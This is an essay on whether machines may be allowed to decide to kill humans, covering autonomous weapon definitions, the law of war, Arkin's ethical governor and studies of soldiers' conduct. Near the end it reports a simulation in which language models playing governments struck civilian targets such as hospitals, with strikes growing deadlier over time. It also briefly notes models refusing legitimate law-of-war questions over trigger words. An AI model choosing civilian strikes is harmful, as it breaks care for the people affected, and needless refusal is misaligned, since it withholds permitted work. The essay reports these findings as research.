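# Whether a Machine May Be Allowed to Kill a Human, and Whether Its Intelligence Changes the Answer

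## What is handed over when a machine decides to kill

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have relied on a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. The dispute is over whether anyone may hand a machine the decision to kill a human being, and whether a more intelligent machine would make that more acceptable. Most of the argument concerns war, though police robots, armed guards and self-driving cars raise similar questions. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The round of November 2026 ended without a firm commitment to limit them, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

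A weapon counts as autonomous only if it both selects and attacks targets on its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the law of war, explains both terms in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers any use of force against it. A missile that steers itself towards a ship does not qualify if an officer picked the ship.

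The person who activates an autonomous weapon gives it a technical description of its target, an area to work in and a period of time, for example armoured vehicles of a certain type, within a given ten square kilometres, during the next two hours. The user of a remote-controlled weapon instead chooses a particular vehicle, at a particular street corner, to attack now. When activating an autonomous weapon, the user does not know exactly which target it will attack, where or when. The human therefore keeps the general decision to use force but hands over the lethal decision, the choice to kill this person, here and now. Whether or not the machine thinks, it makes this decision in the sense that its workings determine who dies, much as a thermostat determines when the heating comes on.

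People also hand over some discretion. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier washing at a stream may lawfully fire, but may also choose not to. The ICRC points out that a human who controls a weapon can hold back even when the target fits the description, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks when the target matches its programmed description.

### From the pressure mine to the artificial mind

The pressure mine is at the bottom of the scale. Whoever lays it knows where it is but not who will step on it or when, so the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war says that mines may count as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". The mine is triggered by weight alone, so a farmer would set it off just as a soldier of the same build would.

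A ship's automatic gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, applies a better test to a simpler problem. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, explains the principle with Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Radar finds an object in the air, and the system uses features such as its speed and direction to determine whether to engage it. These systems target objects, and few people oppose letting a machine shoot down a missile. But a weapon built to destroy objects can also kill people inside or next to them, so the line between weapons against things and weapons against people is less clear than it seems.

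The next step up is a drone that searches for its own target. It circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches its stored target description. The user cannot know what the drone will encounter, such as which vehicle will drive down a road in the next two hours. If the drone runs on machine learning, the user also lacks knowledge of how the weapon itself works. In machine learning, software extracts patterns from many examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. As Müller (2020) observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the programmer does not really know which patterns the system has used. Such a weapon may work as intended for months and then attack something its makers would never have expected, for reasons they have to reconstruct afterwards.

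At the top of the scale, *Warfare* describes a hypothetical machine that selects and attacks targets and also has something like moral agency, so it debates the merits of an action before taking it. If such a machine did wrong of its own accord, it might be odd to blame anyone else.

Weapons do not simply become more morally troubling from the bottom of this scale to the top. A mine is entirely predictable and wholly indiscriminate. A learning drone may discriminate far better, but its user can predict much less about what it will do. An argument against one may therefore have little force against the other.

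People who write about these weapons usually sort them by where the human stands. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the machine can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. The boundaries blur quickly. A commander can switch off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone, which might seem to put the commander on the loop, but *Warfare* classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages by itself. Phalanx and Iron Dome may also allow human control, yet a person's ability to monitor and react is poor next to the machine's. (The sentry guns in actual service in 2018 still needed a human's remote authorisation to fire, so far as the ICRC knew.)

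Even when a human must approve an attack, that human may contribute little to the decision. Russia and Ukraine both use software that gathers battlefield data and gives a commander a list of options, and both say that the commander chooses. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, doubts that outsiders can check this. She also says in *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post, that commanders under time pressure often do as the AI suggests. A commander's approval is therefore weak evidence that the commander made the choice.

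Some weapons in use now may already reach the part of this scale where software picks the final target. In March 2025 Breaking Defense (2025) described the AI in Ukrainian drones as flying only the final approach, to a target that a human had selected. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators believe that no human picked its final target. The drones they examined had no antenna, and each carried a camera and a minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times. An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software looked for something it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it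 hit a wall instead. Experts believe these are the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, writes Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Ukraine may have used such drones earlier. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reports a Ukrainian arms maker's claim that drones attacked soldiers on their own in a trial near Bakhmut, which Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, places two years before the news of it. Both accounts come from interested parties, and the published photographs from Zaporizhzhia show other drones from the attacks, not the one that killed. Still, both accounts describe drones that can find a learned type of target near a chosen place and strike it unaided. Such drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*,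 thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years.

### Whom a soldier may kill, and why

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules come up in almost every argument about autonomous weapons.

Distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objects and forbids attacks aimed at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. No fixed formula settles this comparison, so an officer who wants to destroy a bridge while a bus is crossing has to consider how much the bridge matters today, whether the bus will be gone in five minutes, and whether the chance will come again. The third rule protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through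 surrender, capture or injury. A badly wounded soldier lying in a ditch has this protection even without having raised a white flag, but from a distance might look like someone lying in ambush.

These rules assume that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, which needs explaining because in ordinary life killing a stranger is among the worst things a person can do. In the traditional account in just war theory, combatants on both sides threaten each other, and by taking up that role each loses the ordinary immunity from attack and gains permission to attack in return. This account applies to soldiers as a class, including army cooks and sleeping conscripts, who threaten nobody at that moment. Revisionist philosophers object that a soldier who defends a village against invaders has done nothing to lose the right to life, and that only people who bear some responsibility for an unjust threat are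 liable to defensive killing.

The disagreement changes what a machine would have to determine before killing someone. On the traditional account, it must detect whether the person is a combatant or a civilian, and whether they are still fighting or hors de combat. On the revisionist account, the justice of the war and the target's own part in it also matter, and human soldiers seldom know much about either. Both accounts require that something about the target justifies the killing. A weapon that hits the right people by luck does not meet that requirement, however accurate it has been.

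### Objections that better machines would answer

The ICRC divides the ethical case against autonomous weapons into objections based on the limits of the technology and objections that hold whatever the technology can do. Philosophers call the first kind contingent, because they rest on a present defect in the machines and lapse once it is fixed. For example, a drone's inability to tell a rifle from a rake may be a decisive reason not to use the drone now. One non-contingent objection is that a human being must stand behind each decision to kill, which would apply even to a machine that never made an error.

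Some objections are hard to classify as contingent or non-contingent. One is that a machine cannot take moral responsibility for what it does. This objection is non-contingent because no improvement in accuracy would meet it, yet it would lapse if engineers one day built a machine that could take responsibility. An objection therefore counts as non-contingent if it survives every gain in performance, even if it depends on a fact about machines that might change.

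Whether an objection is non-contingent doesn't settle how much it weighs. A pro tanto reason always counts against an act, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is always something of a wrong, but it is right to break it to pull a child out of a river. An absolute ban allows no such weighing. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would wrongly kill twelve civilians and machines would wrongly kill ten. People who think machine killing is absolutely wrong will send the soldiers, while people who think it is pro tanto wrong have to ask whether saving two lives outweighs the wrong and, if not, whether saving two hundred would. Writers on both sides often wrongly infer from "this objection will never go away" that "nothing could justify the weapon".

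### Five things that pass for intelligence

Whether a more intelligent machine would answer an objection to letting machines kill depends on what "intelligent" means. Müller counts any artificial system as intelligent if its complex behaviour helps it reach goals. This covers both programs that excel at one task and the project of building a generally intelligent agent. When he discusses how people use such systems, he takes no position on whether they truly have intelligence or other mental properties, and he quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's phrase "non-conscious but highly intelligent algorithms". Debates about killing need finer distinctions, because "intelligent" can refer to at least five different qualities.

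| Quality | What it is | How it might show in an armed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | How reliably a machine does one specified task | It tells a tank from a tractor |
| General intelligence | The ability to reach correct judgments and plan well across varied situations | It works out that the column of cars is a funeral and changes its plan |
| Good moral judgment | Reliably reaching the right verdict on what ought to happen | It holds fire when a lawful attack would be pointless |
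| Moral agency | Understanding moral reasons, acting on them and being a fit target for praise or blame | It answers for a wrongful death |
| Consciousness | Having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being | It feels horror at a killing, or feels anything at all |

An imaginary case shows that a machine can have some of these qualities without the others. An army tests a machine for two years. It separates soldiers from civilians more reliably than the army's best observers. It also plans supply routes, reads the local newspapers and handles situations nobody prepared it for. The army gives it hard cases, such as a sniper on a hospital roof or a general who travels with his children, and its verdicts match those that experienced officers and lawyers reach after a week of argument. Its record shows that it has competence, general intelligence and good moral judgment.

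Then it makes a mistake and a family dies. The engineers find and correct the fault. Nobody proposes to punish the machine, and nothing in its two-year record would make punishment reasonable. The machine might produce those excellent verdicts because it understands why children's lives matter, or it might produce them without understanding, as a printed table gives the times of the tides. Its record is consistent with either explanation, and equally with a machine that experiences nothing. So a machine can have competence, general intelligence and good moral judgment without moral agency or consciousness.

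Some philosophers would object to the example at an earlier step. They say that judging a killing to be murder requires understanding what murder means to the people it affects, and that a machine without this understanding only imitates moral judgment. They may be right about the word "judgment", but even on their view the machine's verdicts could be correct, which is all that the table's third row requires. The example does not show that anyone can build a machine that gives correct verdicts.

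Moral agency and consciousness are also distinct. A dog has experiences but is not a moral agent; its owner may scold it for biting the postman, but nobody holds it guilty. People disagree about whether something that experiences nothing could be a moral agent.

Once the five qualities are separated, we can ask which one the machine lacks according to each argument against letting machines kill. If the objection is that a drone aimed at a tank hits a wall and kills bystanders, the machine lacks competence, which engineers may supply. If the objection is that nobody can fairly take the blame, the machine lacks moral agency, and greater accuracy won't help. A few arguments don't depend on the machine lacking any of these qualities. For example, the ICRC reports the view that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not apply any intent to the specific attack that follows. This objection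 is about the commander, so it would still apply if the machine had all five qualities.

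## The argument that machines could kill fewer people wrongly

The case for letting machines kill starts from the record of soldiers. People in combat kill civilians out of fear, revenge and confusion. If a machine did so less often, an army that refused to use it would be accepting deaths it could have prevented. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an army chooses between ways of fighting, what matters most is how many people it will kill wrongly.
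2. Engineers can build machines that kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do.
3. Armies may therefore use such machines, and perhaps must.

A wrongful killing here means one that violates distinction or proportionality, or whose victim was hors de combat. The argument also depends on the army having good reason to fight, since even very accurate machines would not justify an invasion.

### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

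The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the second premise its best-known defence in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* in 2010. He expects armed robots to be more ethical than human soldiers can be, though not perfectly ethical. His first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint at night. The soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a man taking his wife to hospital, and waiting for a better look may be fatal. A robot can wait, because if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier. Another of Arkin's reasons, as restated in IEEE Spectrum, is that machines can take on risk on behalf of civilians, which soldiers learn to do but sometimes fail to do.

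Engineers can also build robots without fear or anger, which cloud soldiers' judgment. Arkin adds that robots could avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit each new piece of information into what they already believe. This may have been one reason the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots may carry better sensors, such as radar that works through walls, and they can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. A robot fighting alongside soldiers could record and report their crimes, and its presence alone might deter soldiers from committing them.

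These reasons describe what engineers could build, but an army may want something else. If a robot costs several million dollars, its owner still has a motive to program it to shoot early to protect it. The drone that apparently picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia felt no fear or anger, but that did not protect its victims. Software can also have its own version of scenario fulfilment. A program that has learned to associate long objects on men's shoulders with rocket launchers may mistake a pipe on a builder's shoulder for one.

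Arkin concedes much of this. In 2010 he said it was too early to know whether the work would succeed. He called the remaining problems daunting, including putting the law of war into a form a machine can apply and telling combatants from civilians. His proposal included an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. In a later exchange he called the present level of civilian deaths "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but recommended autonomous weapons only for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. So he defends the second premise only for particular missions, and a robot that passes the test on a guarded border may not pass it in a market.

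### What the surveys of soldiers measured

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a survey of American troops in Iraq. Harben (2007) reports in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that an Army team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006. The questionnaires were anonymous and, for the first time, covered battlefield ethics.

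About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants. Forty-seven percent of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that civilians deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops would have treated all civilians as insurgents. Over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

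However, the survey measured mistreatment, not wrongful killing. Mistreatment meant hitting or kicking a civilian or destroying property unnecessarily, and Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, adds stealing. Wood also quotes the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, who said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them. That may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the tenth of respondents who admitted mistreating someone.

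For the survey, officials also chose the units with the most exposure to combat, according to *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007). The results therefore probably overstate the average soldier's misconduct, though they may be fairly accurate for the soldiers who do most of the killing. Published figures from the survey disagree on how many soldiers would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. Arkin's numbers imply 55% and Jelinek gives a little more than half, but *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44%.

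Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans, in which every man who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. The same was true of a third of the men in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat. These figures count witnesses and murderers together, so we can't tell from them how many men murdered noncombatants. Neither study gives a rate of wrongful killing for soldiers, and Arkin's article gives none for machines. Still, the studies make it hard to believe that having a human pull the trigger reliably protects civilians.

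### Better than which human?

Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. But soldiers' behaviour can change, as Warner and colleagues found when a US division in Iraq introduced ethics training in the winter of 2007–08. Officers and sergeants spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing clips from war films, such as *Platoon*, with the soldiers they led. The researchers surveyed random samples from one brigade before and after. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% of 397 soldiers to 5.0% of 421, and the share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Reports of hitting or kicking civilians also fell, from 6.1% to 3.3%, though that drop could be due to chance.

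The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who had just heard the right answers from their own leaders may have changed their written answers more than their behavior. But if even half of the improvement was real, a robot that only did better than the untrained soldiers of 2006 would be a worse choice than an afternoon of training. A commander who can pick the most disciplined company for a delicate task should compare the robot with that company.

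It is even harder for an autonomous weapon to do better than a human helped by a machine. Better sensors and faster sorting of information can also help a person at a screen, and a robot can record war crimes without being armed. Like a robot, a remote pilot has no life to protect on the battlefield. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) suggests that drone pilots may also be less prone than other troops to frustration, peer pressure and the wish for revenge. Most of Arkin's reasons therefore support taking soldiers off the battlefield, but they do not settle whether a person or a machine should choose the targets.

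Arkin answers that distance has its own danger, because people who kill from far away can pretend they are not killing human beings. The evidence is mixed. Olsthoorn cites research on British crews of the Reaper drone, who may be more emotionally engaged with what happens below than the crew of a low-flying jet. Hurried commanders may also leave the decision to the software that is meant to help them. If they mostly do as it suggests, their approval is close to a formality. Autonomy has a clearer advantage where a person would be too slow or where the enemy jams the radio link.

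In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) still envisages soldiers and autonomous systems working in teams, with the machines monitoring everyone's conduct. For such teams, the useful comparison is between ways of dividing the work between soldiers and machines, including one in which the machine monitors and advises but never fires.

Sometimes the alternative to using a machine is not to attack at all. Olsthoorn notes that drones may kill fewer civilians than manned aircraft would in the same circumstances, but that states also use them for targeted killings in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where they would not consider sending manned aircraft. If an autonomous weapon makes possible a raid that nobody would otherwise have launched, every civilian it kills is an additional death, even if soldiers would have killed more on the same raid.

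Some critics set the standard at no wrongful killings. That is the right standard for judging a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian, because he could have held fire, and no court would acquit him because his comrades had shot more. But a commander choosing between soldiers and machines can expect some wrongful killings either way, so it would be odd to tell her to ignore which choice will cause fewer.

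### From permission to duty

The philosopher Bradley Strawser extends the argument to the lives of an army's own soldiers. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes, anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. Such a risk is acceptable only if it helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. Strawser concludes that armies engaged in justified action have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft.

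The same reasoning seems to extend to autonomous weapons. If a machine can clear a tunnel as justly as a patrol can, sending the patrol risks lives unnecessarily. But a remote pilot is already out of danger, so the principle supports autonomy only where remote control won't work, such as in a tunnel that blocks radio signals. The principle also requires that the means not violate justice, so someone who thinks it unjust to let a machine decide to kill can accept the principle and still send the patrol. Strawser thinks there is a serious moral reason against autonomous weapons, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

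A rival tradition holds that soldiers should accept danger. The just war theorist Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must try to prevent civilian deaths, at some risk to themselves, as well as avoid intending them. In NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. The bombing would have been more precise if the pilots had flown lower, where they were easier to hit. An unmanned aircraft can fly low without endangering a pilot. The *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* points out that if Walzer means only that soldiers must take risks when this is necessary to avoid harming civilians, his view does not count against remote weapons.

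In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) argues that protecting civilians could also make it a duty to use autonomous weapons. In his example, an officer in a just war must capture a position to prevent large-scale attacks on civilians. The only available company would probably fail to spare noncombatants, while a highly advanced machine would distinguish them accurately. Kahn thinks the officer must use the machine. In a second case, the company is disciplined and unlikely to target civilians, but the machine is even more reliable. Kahn thinks the officer must still use the machine unless something else counts against it, because there is always a pro tanto reason to choose the means most likely to spare noncombatants. He concludes that human virtue may then have to give way to "inhuman technological excellence".

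The reasoning resembles the case for using a precise bomb when a cruder one would also work, and it is persuasive for an officer who really is in this position. But Kahn's officer knows how each company and the machine will perform, which real officers seldom do. A duty to use a better weapon already in the depot also differs from a duty to develop one, which would have to take account of who else will get the weapon and what they will do with it.

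MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, presents a starker choice between a bad human who would kill someone undeserving of death and a good robot that would kill only the deserving. He says we would pick the robot, and infers that what matters is "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whether or not a human controls it. The example does show that preventing a wrongful killing can matter more than having a human decide. But people would just as readily choose a good human over a bad robot. To find out whether the human decision has any value of its own, we would have to compare a human and a robot that would kill exactly the same people.

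MacIntosh also counts the harm to whoever does the killing. If some deaths were necessary to save many other lives, a machine could cause them without being left traumatised or more willing to do evil later, as a soldier might be. This is a real benefit, but it comes from the machine's lack of a conscience, and soldiers' consciences also stop some killings.

### An example with invented figures

Defenders of the second premise usually cite error rates, but the first premise is about the number of people killed. A lower error rate does not guarantee that fewer people are killed. The following figures are invented.

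| Who attacks | Attacks in one period | Share that are wrongful | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Machines, used equally often | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Cheap machines, used more often | 2,500 | 2% | 50 |
| Machines during a shared software fault | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

If the army attacks as often as before, the machines prevent 30 wrongful attacks in each period. But if they are cheap and risk no soldiers' lives, the army may attack more often. At 2,500 attacks, the number of wrongful attacks is back to 50. In general, the reduction disappears once the number of attacks has grown by the same factor as the error rate has fallen, which is two and a half in this example.

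A defender of the machines can reply that the army now makes 2,450 lawful attacks for its 50 wrongful ones, compared with 950 by soldiers, and that the extra attacks might end the war sooner. They might if they serve a purpose. But if the army makes them only because attacking has become easier, the result may just be more deaths, most of them from lawful attacks.

The last row concerns machines that run the same software. A faulty update can make them all err at once, whereas a panicking soldier endangers only the people nearby. Suppose this happens in one period out of 100, and that 40% of attacks in that period are wrongful. The average error rate is then (99 × 2% + 1 × 40%) ÷ 100, or 2.38%. Over all 100 periods, the machines make 2,380 wrongful attacks, less than half the soldiers' 5,000. But unless somebody notices the fault and switches the machines off, 400 of those attacks happen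 in a single period, eight times as many as the soldiers would make in it.

Testing may not reveal such a fault. If it strikes at random, an army that tests its machines for 50 periods has about a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.99 to the power of 50), in which case it will report an error rate of 2%. The two problems also compound. At 2,500 attacks per period, an average error rate of 2.38% means 5,950 wrongful attacks over the 100 periods, more than the soldiers' 5,000, even though the machines are more accurate on average.

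### If the figures held

Suppose an army could replace its soldiers with machines that err in 2% of attacks instead of 5%, that it would attack no more often than before, and that the machines had no hidden faults. Refusing to use them would then lead to 30 more wrongful attacks in every thousand. Anyone who opposes the machines under those conditions has to explain what justifies the additional wrongful attacks.

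A critic can accept that machines would kill fewer people wrongly and still object, because the machines might wrongly attack people whom soldiers would have spared. An army that replaced soldiers with machines might kill fewer men who run from a checkpoint but more farmers whose tools look like rifles. The farmers could complain that the army had moved the danger onto them to protect somebody else. Partly for this reason, Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons on the ground that they can distribute risk fairly, and not only on the total number of wrongful deaths.

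The count also leaves out people whom an army may lawfully kill, such as the soldier washing at the stream. A machine that always fired on such people would have a perfect record by the first premise's standard.

The critic can also deny that the conclusion follows from the premises. Even if the number of wrongful killings matters more than any other single consideration, several others together might outweigh a small difference in that number. The conclusion follows only if the lives saved outweigh everything else that counts against the machines. Someone who thinks it pro tanto wrong to let a machine decide to kill might accept one extra wrongful attack in a thousand to avoid that wrong, but not 30 in a thousand.

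Greater intelligence strengthens the second premise most. A more competent machine makes fewer errors at tasks its designers foresaw, and general intelligence would help with tasks they didn't foresee. Arkin's argument could then apply in towns as well as at guarded borders. The premise doesn't require the machine to understand why killing a child is terrible. Arkin (2014) raises the possibility that robots could follow the law as well as soldiers do without a human being's full moral faculties.

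However, more intelligent software would also give better advice, so a human using it would be harder to outperform. All copies of a program would still share its faults, however intelligent it was. The number of attacks also depends largely on the people who order them. If a smarter machine erred in only 1% of its attacks, an army that used it for 5,000 attacks would again carry out 50 wrongful ones.

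## Whether a machine can tell whom it may kill

Arkin's case for armed robots works only if a machine can tell whom it may lawfully kill. Many critics reply that no machine can do this reliably enough. Their objection depends on what machines can do, so greater intelligence bears on it more directly than on any other objection. The judgment involves several tasks in sequence, and engineers have made more progress on some than on others.

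### Seven steps before a shot

Before a lawful attack on a person, somebody or something has to get through roughly these steps.

| Step | What the machine needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a person | What people look like from any angle, in poor light or half hidden | It misses a child behind a wall and leaves her out of every later step |
| Classify the person | What separates fighters from civilians here, including local exceptions | A herdsman carries a rifle because men in his valley customarily do |
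| Infer what the person is doing | What people usually get up to in such a place | It takes children climbing on a disused tank for its crew |
| Check for surrender or injury | How people look when they give up or can no longer fight | A badly wounded soldier lies as still as one in ambush |
| Estimate civilian harm | Who is nearby or indoors, and what the weapon will do to them | Its camera cannot see the families in the cellar |
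| Weigh that harm against military advantage | What this attack adds to the commander's plan today | It destroys a bridge that the enemy stopped using yesterday |
| Decide whether to wait | How the scene will change and whether the chance will return | It fires a minute before the bus leaves the bridge |

Detection mostly requires good sensors and many training images. Weighing harm against military advantage requires knowledge that a camera can't provide: the commander's plan, the enemy's likely response and the other ways of achieving the same goal.

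Errors also accumulate. If a machine gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors at different steps are independent, it gets all seven right in about 93% of cases (0.99 to the power of 7). Not every error kills somebody. A machine that mistakes a fighter for a farmer holds its fire, and designers can bias it towards that kind of mistake. It will then miss more targets, which an army under attack may not accept for long.

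Some failures come from missing information, which better reasoning cannot supply. From a kilometre up, a wounded soldier and one lying in ambush may look the same. If they do, no machine, however intelligent, could use that image to tell them apart, and neither could a human. A more intelligent machine could, however, recognise that it cannot tell, and then fly closer or wait.

### The ethical governor

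The best-known attempt to put such steps into software dates from the 2000s. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, presented a prototype that they had run in simulation. Researchers generally regard Arkin's governor as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Its name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. The software sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out, and it works like this:

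1. The robot's controller proposes a lethal action, such as firing a missile at a group of soldiers.
2. The governor checks whether the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission. Below it, the robot may not attack, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
3. The governor goes through a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and others from the rules of engagement, a force's orders on when it may fire. One violation is enough for a veto.
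4. It checks whether any order obliges the robot to attack this kind of target. If none does, the robot holds its fire.
5. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would do the least harm to others. A table gives the acceptable harm for a target of this importance. If the harm is too great, the governor tries a weaker weapon, and if no weapon will do, it vetoes the attack.
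6. The attack goes ahead, or the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the operator.

In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a point from which to drop a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, and allowed the attack even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

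Both results look sensible, but people had already made the hardest judgments. The governor received the target's importance as a number from 1 to 5. The table allowed no collateral damage at level 1, a little at level 2, and a great deal at level 5, and Arkin and colleagues called these values purely hypothetical. An officer has to work out how much a particular convoy matters that day and how many lives that is worth, whereas the governor was given the first answer and looked up the second. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey published a decade later, in 2020, concludes that no known ethical governor could perform the inference that proportionality requires.

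The governor also depends on the information it receives being correct. Arkin and colleagues describe accurate target identification as a major assumption of their research. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this its central complaint, arguing that the robot must classify a situation correctly before any rule can help it. The prototype's logic makes the problem worse, because its ban on attacks near cultural property takes effect only if the software has already recorded a landmark near the target. If the map leaves out a shrine, the program finds no violation. Missing information about the surroundings therefore makes the program more likely to permit an attack, whereas a careful officer would treat it as a reason not to fire.

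Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department would use the design. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that one hands in such a project and gets "little or no feedback". A later version, for health care, monitors how patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers treat each other. Even if ethics can be written as rules, a governor needs another source of information about what is happening around the robot.

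### Does the task need general intelligence?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2016 that this missing part amounts to nearly everything a human mind can do. He found it hard to imagine how a computer without human-level general intelligence could judge proportionality or recognise people who are hors de combat, because the same visible facts mean different things in different contexts. A foreign warship in a country's waters may have permission to pass through. A warship holed below the waterline, with every sailor working to keep it afloat, threatens nobody, but it may look the same on radar as it did before.

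Engineers have proposed technical workarounds, such as a beacon that soldiers switch on when they surrender. This might work for ships, but an unconscious man cannot switch on a beacon. Such devices cannot help a machine judge proportionality, because the military advantage of an attack depends on the balance of forces, what the enemy will do next and sometimes politics.

Sparrow's claim about the task still looks right for a weapon that roams freely among people, but he also forecast that machines would remain far from such judgments for the foreseeable future, and that now looks wrong. Large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions and make plans, can now discuss a bridge's importance to an offensive or explain why a neutral ship is in a strait. Researchers have begun to measure whether they do this reliably enough to control a weapon.

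### Knowing the law and acting on it

Language models know the law of war fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions. Language models drafted the questions from sources that included the law of war as the US military teaches it, its rules of engagement and its ethics regulation, and people checked them. The best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, scored 95.4%, and the weakest, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1%. Most of the models were small or already old, so newer ones would probably do better. Even the stronger models did less well on moral reasoning and on the treatment of detainees. A few refused to answer some questions, apparently because words like "engage" set off their safety filters.

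Such a test leaves out much of the judgment that targeting requires. In one sample question, a unit has found a target, and destroying it would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the rule of proportionality and adds that the unit must take feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by recognising the rule, without having to find the civilians, estimate the advantage or judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

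Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, looked instead at what models choose to attack. He ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy as well as strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

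All three models attacked civilian targets in some runs of the simulated war. The share of runs with at least one such strike ranged from 16.7% to 66.7% across the models. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. GPT-4o tied for first place on the questions about the law but still struck civilian targets, which it chose from a menu that named them rather than identifying them from sensor data.

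Each run allowed 252 actions, so civilian strikes were rare even for LLaMA. Drinkall counts a commercial airport as civilian, although an air force might be using it in a real war. The models were playing governments, not steering weapons, and no human officers played the same game for comparison. All three models are also well behind the best of late 2026. Still, the study shows that a high score on the rules is poor evidence of restraint, and that testing one decision at a time could miss behaviour that gets worse as a conflict goes on.

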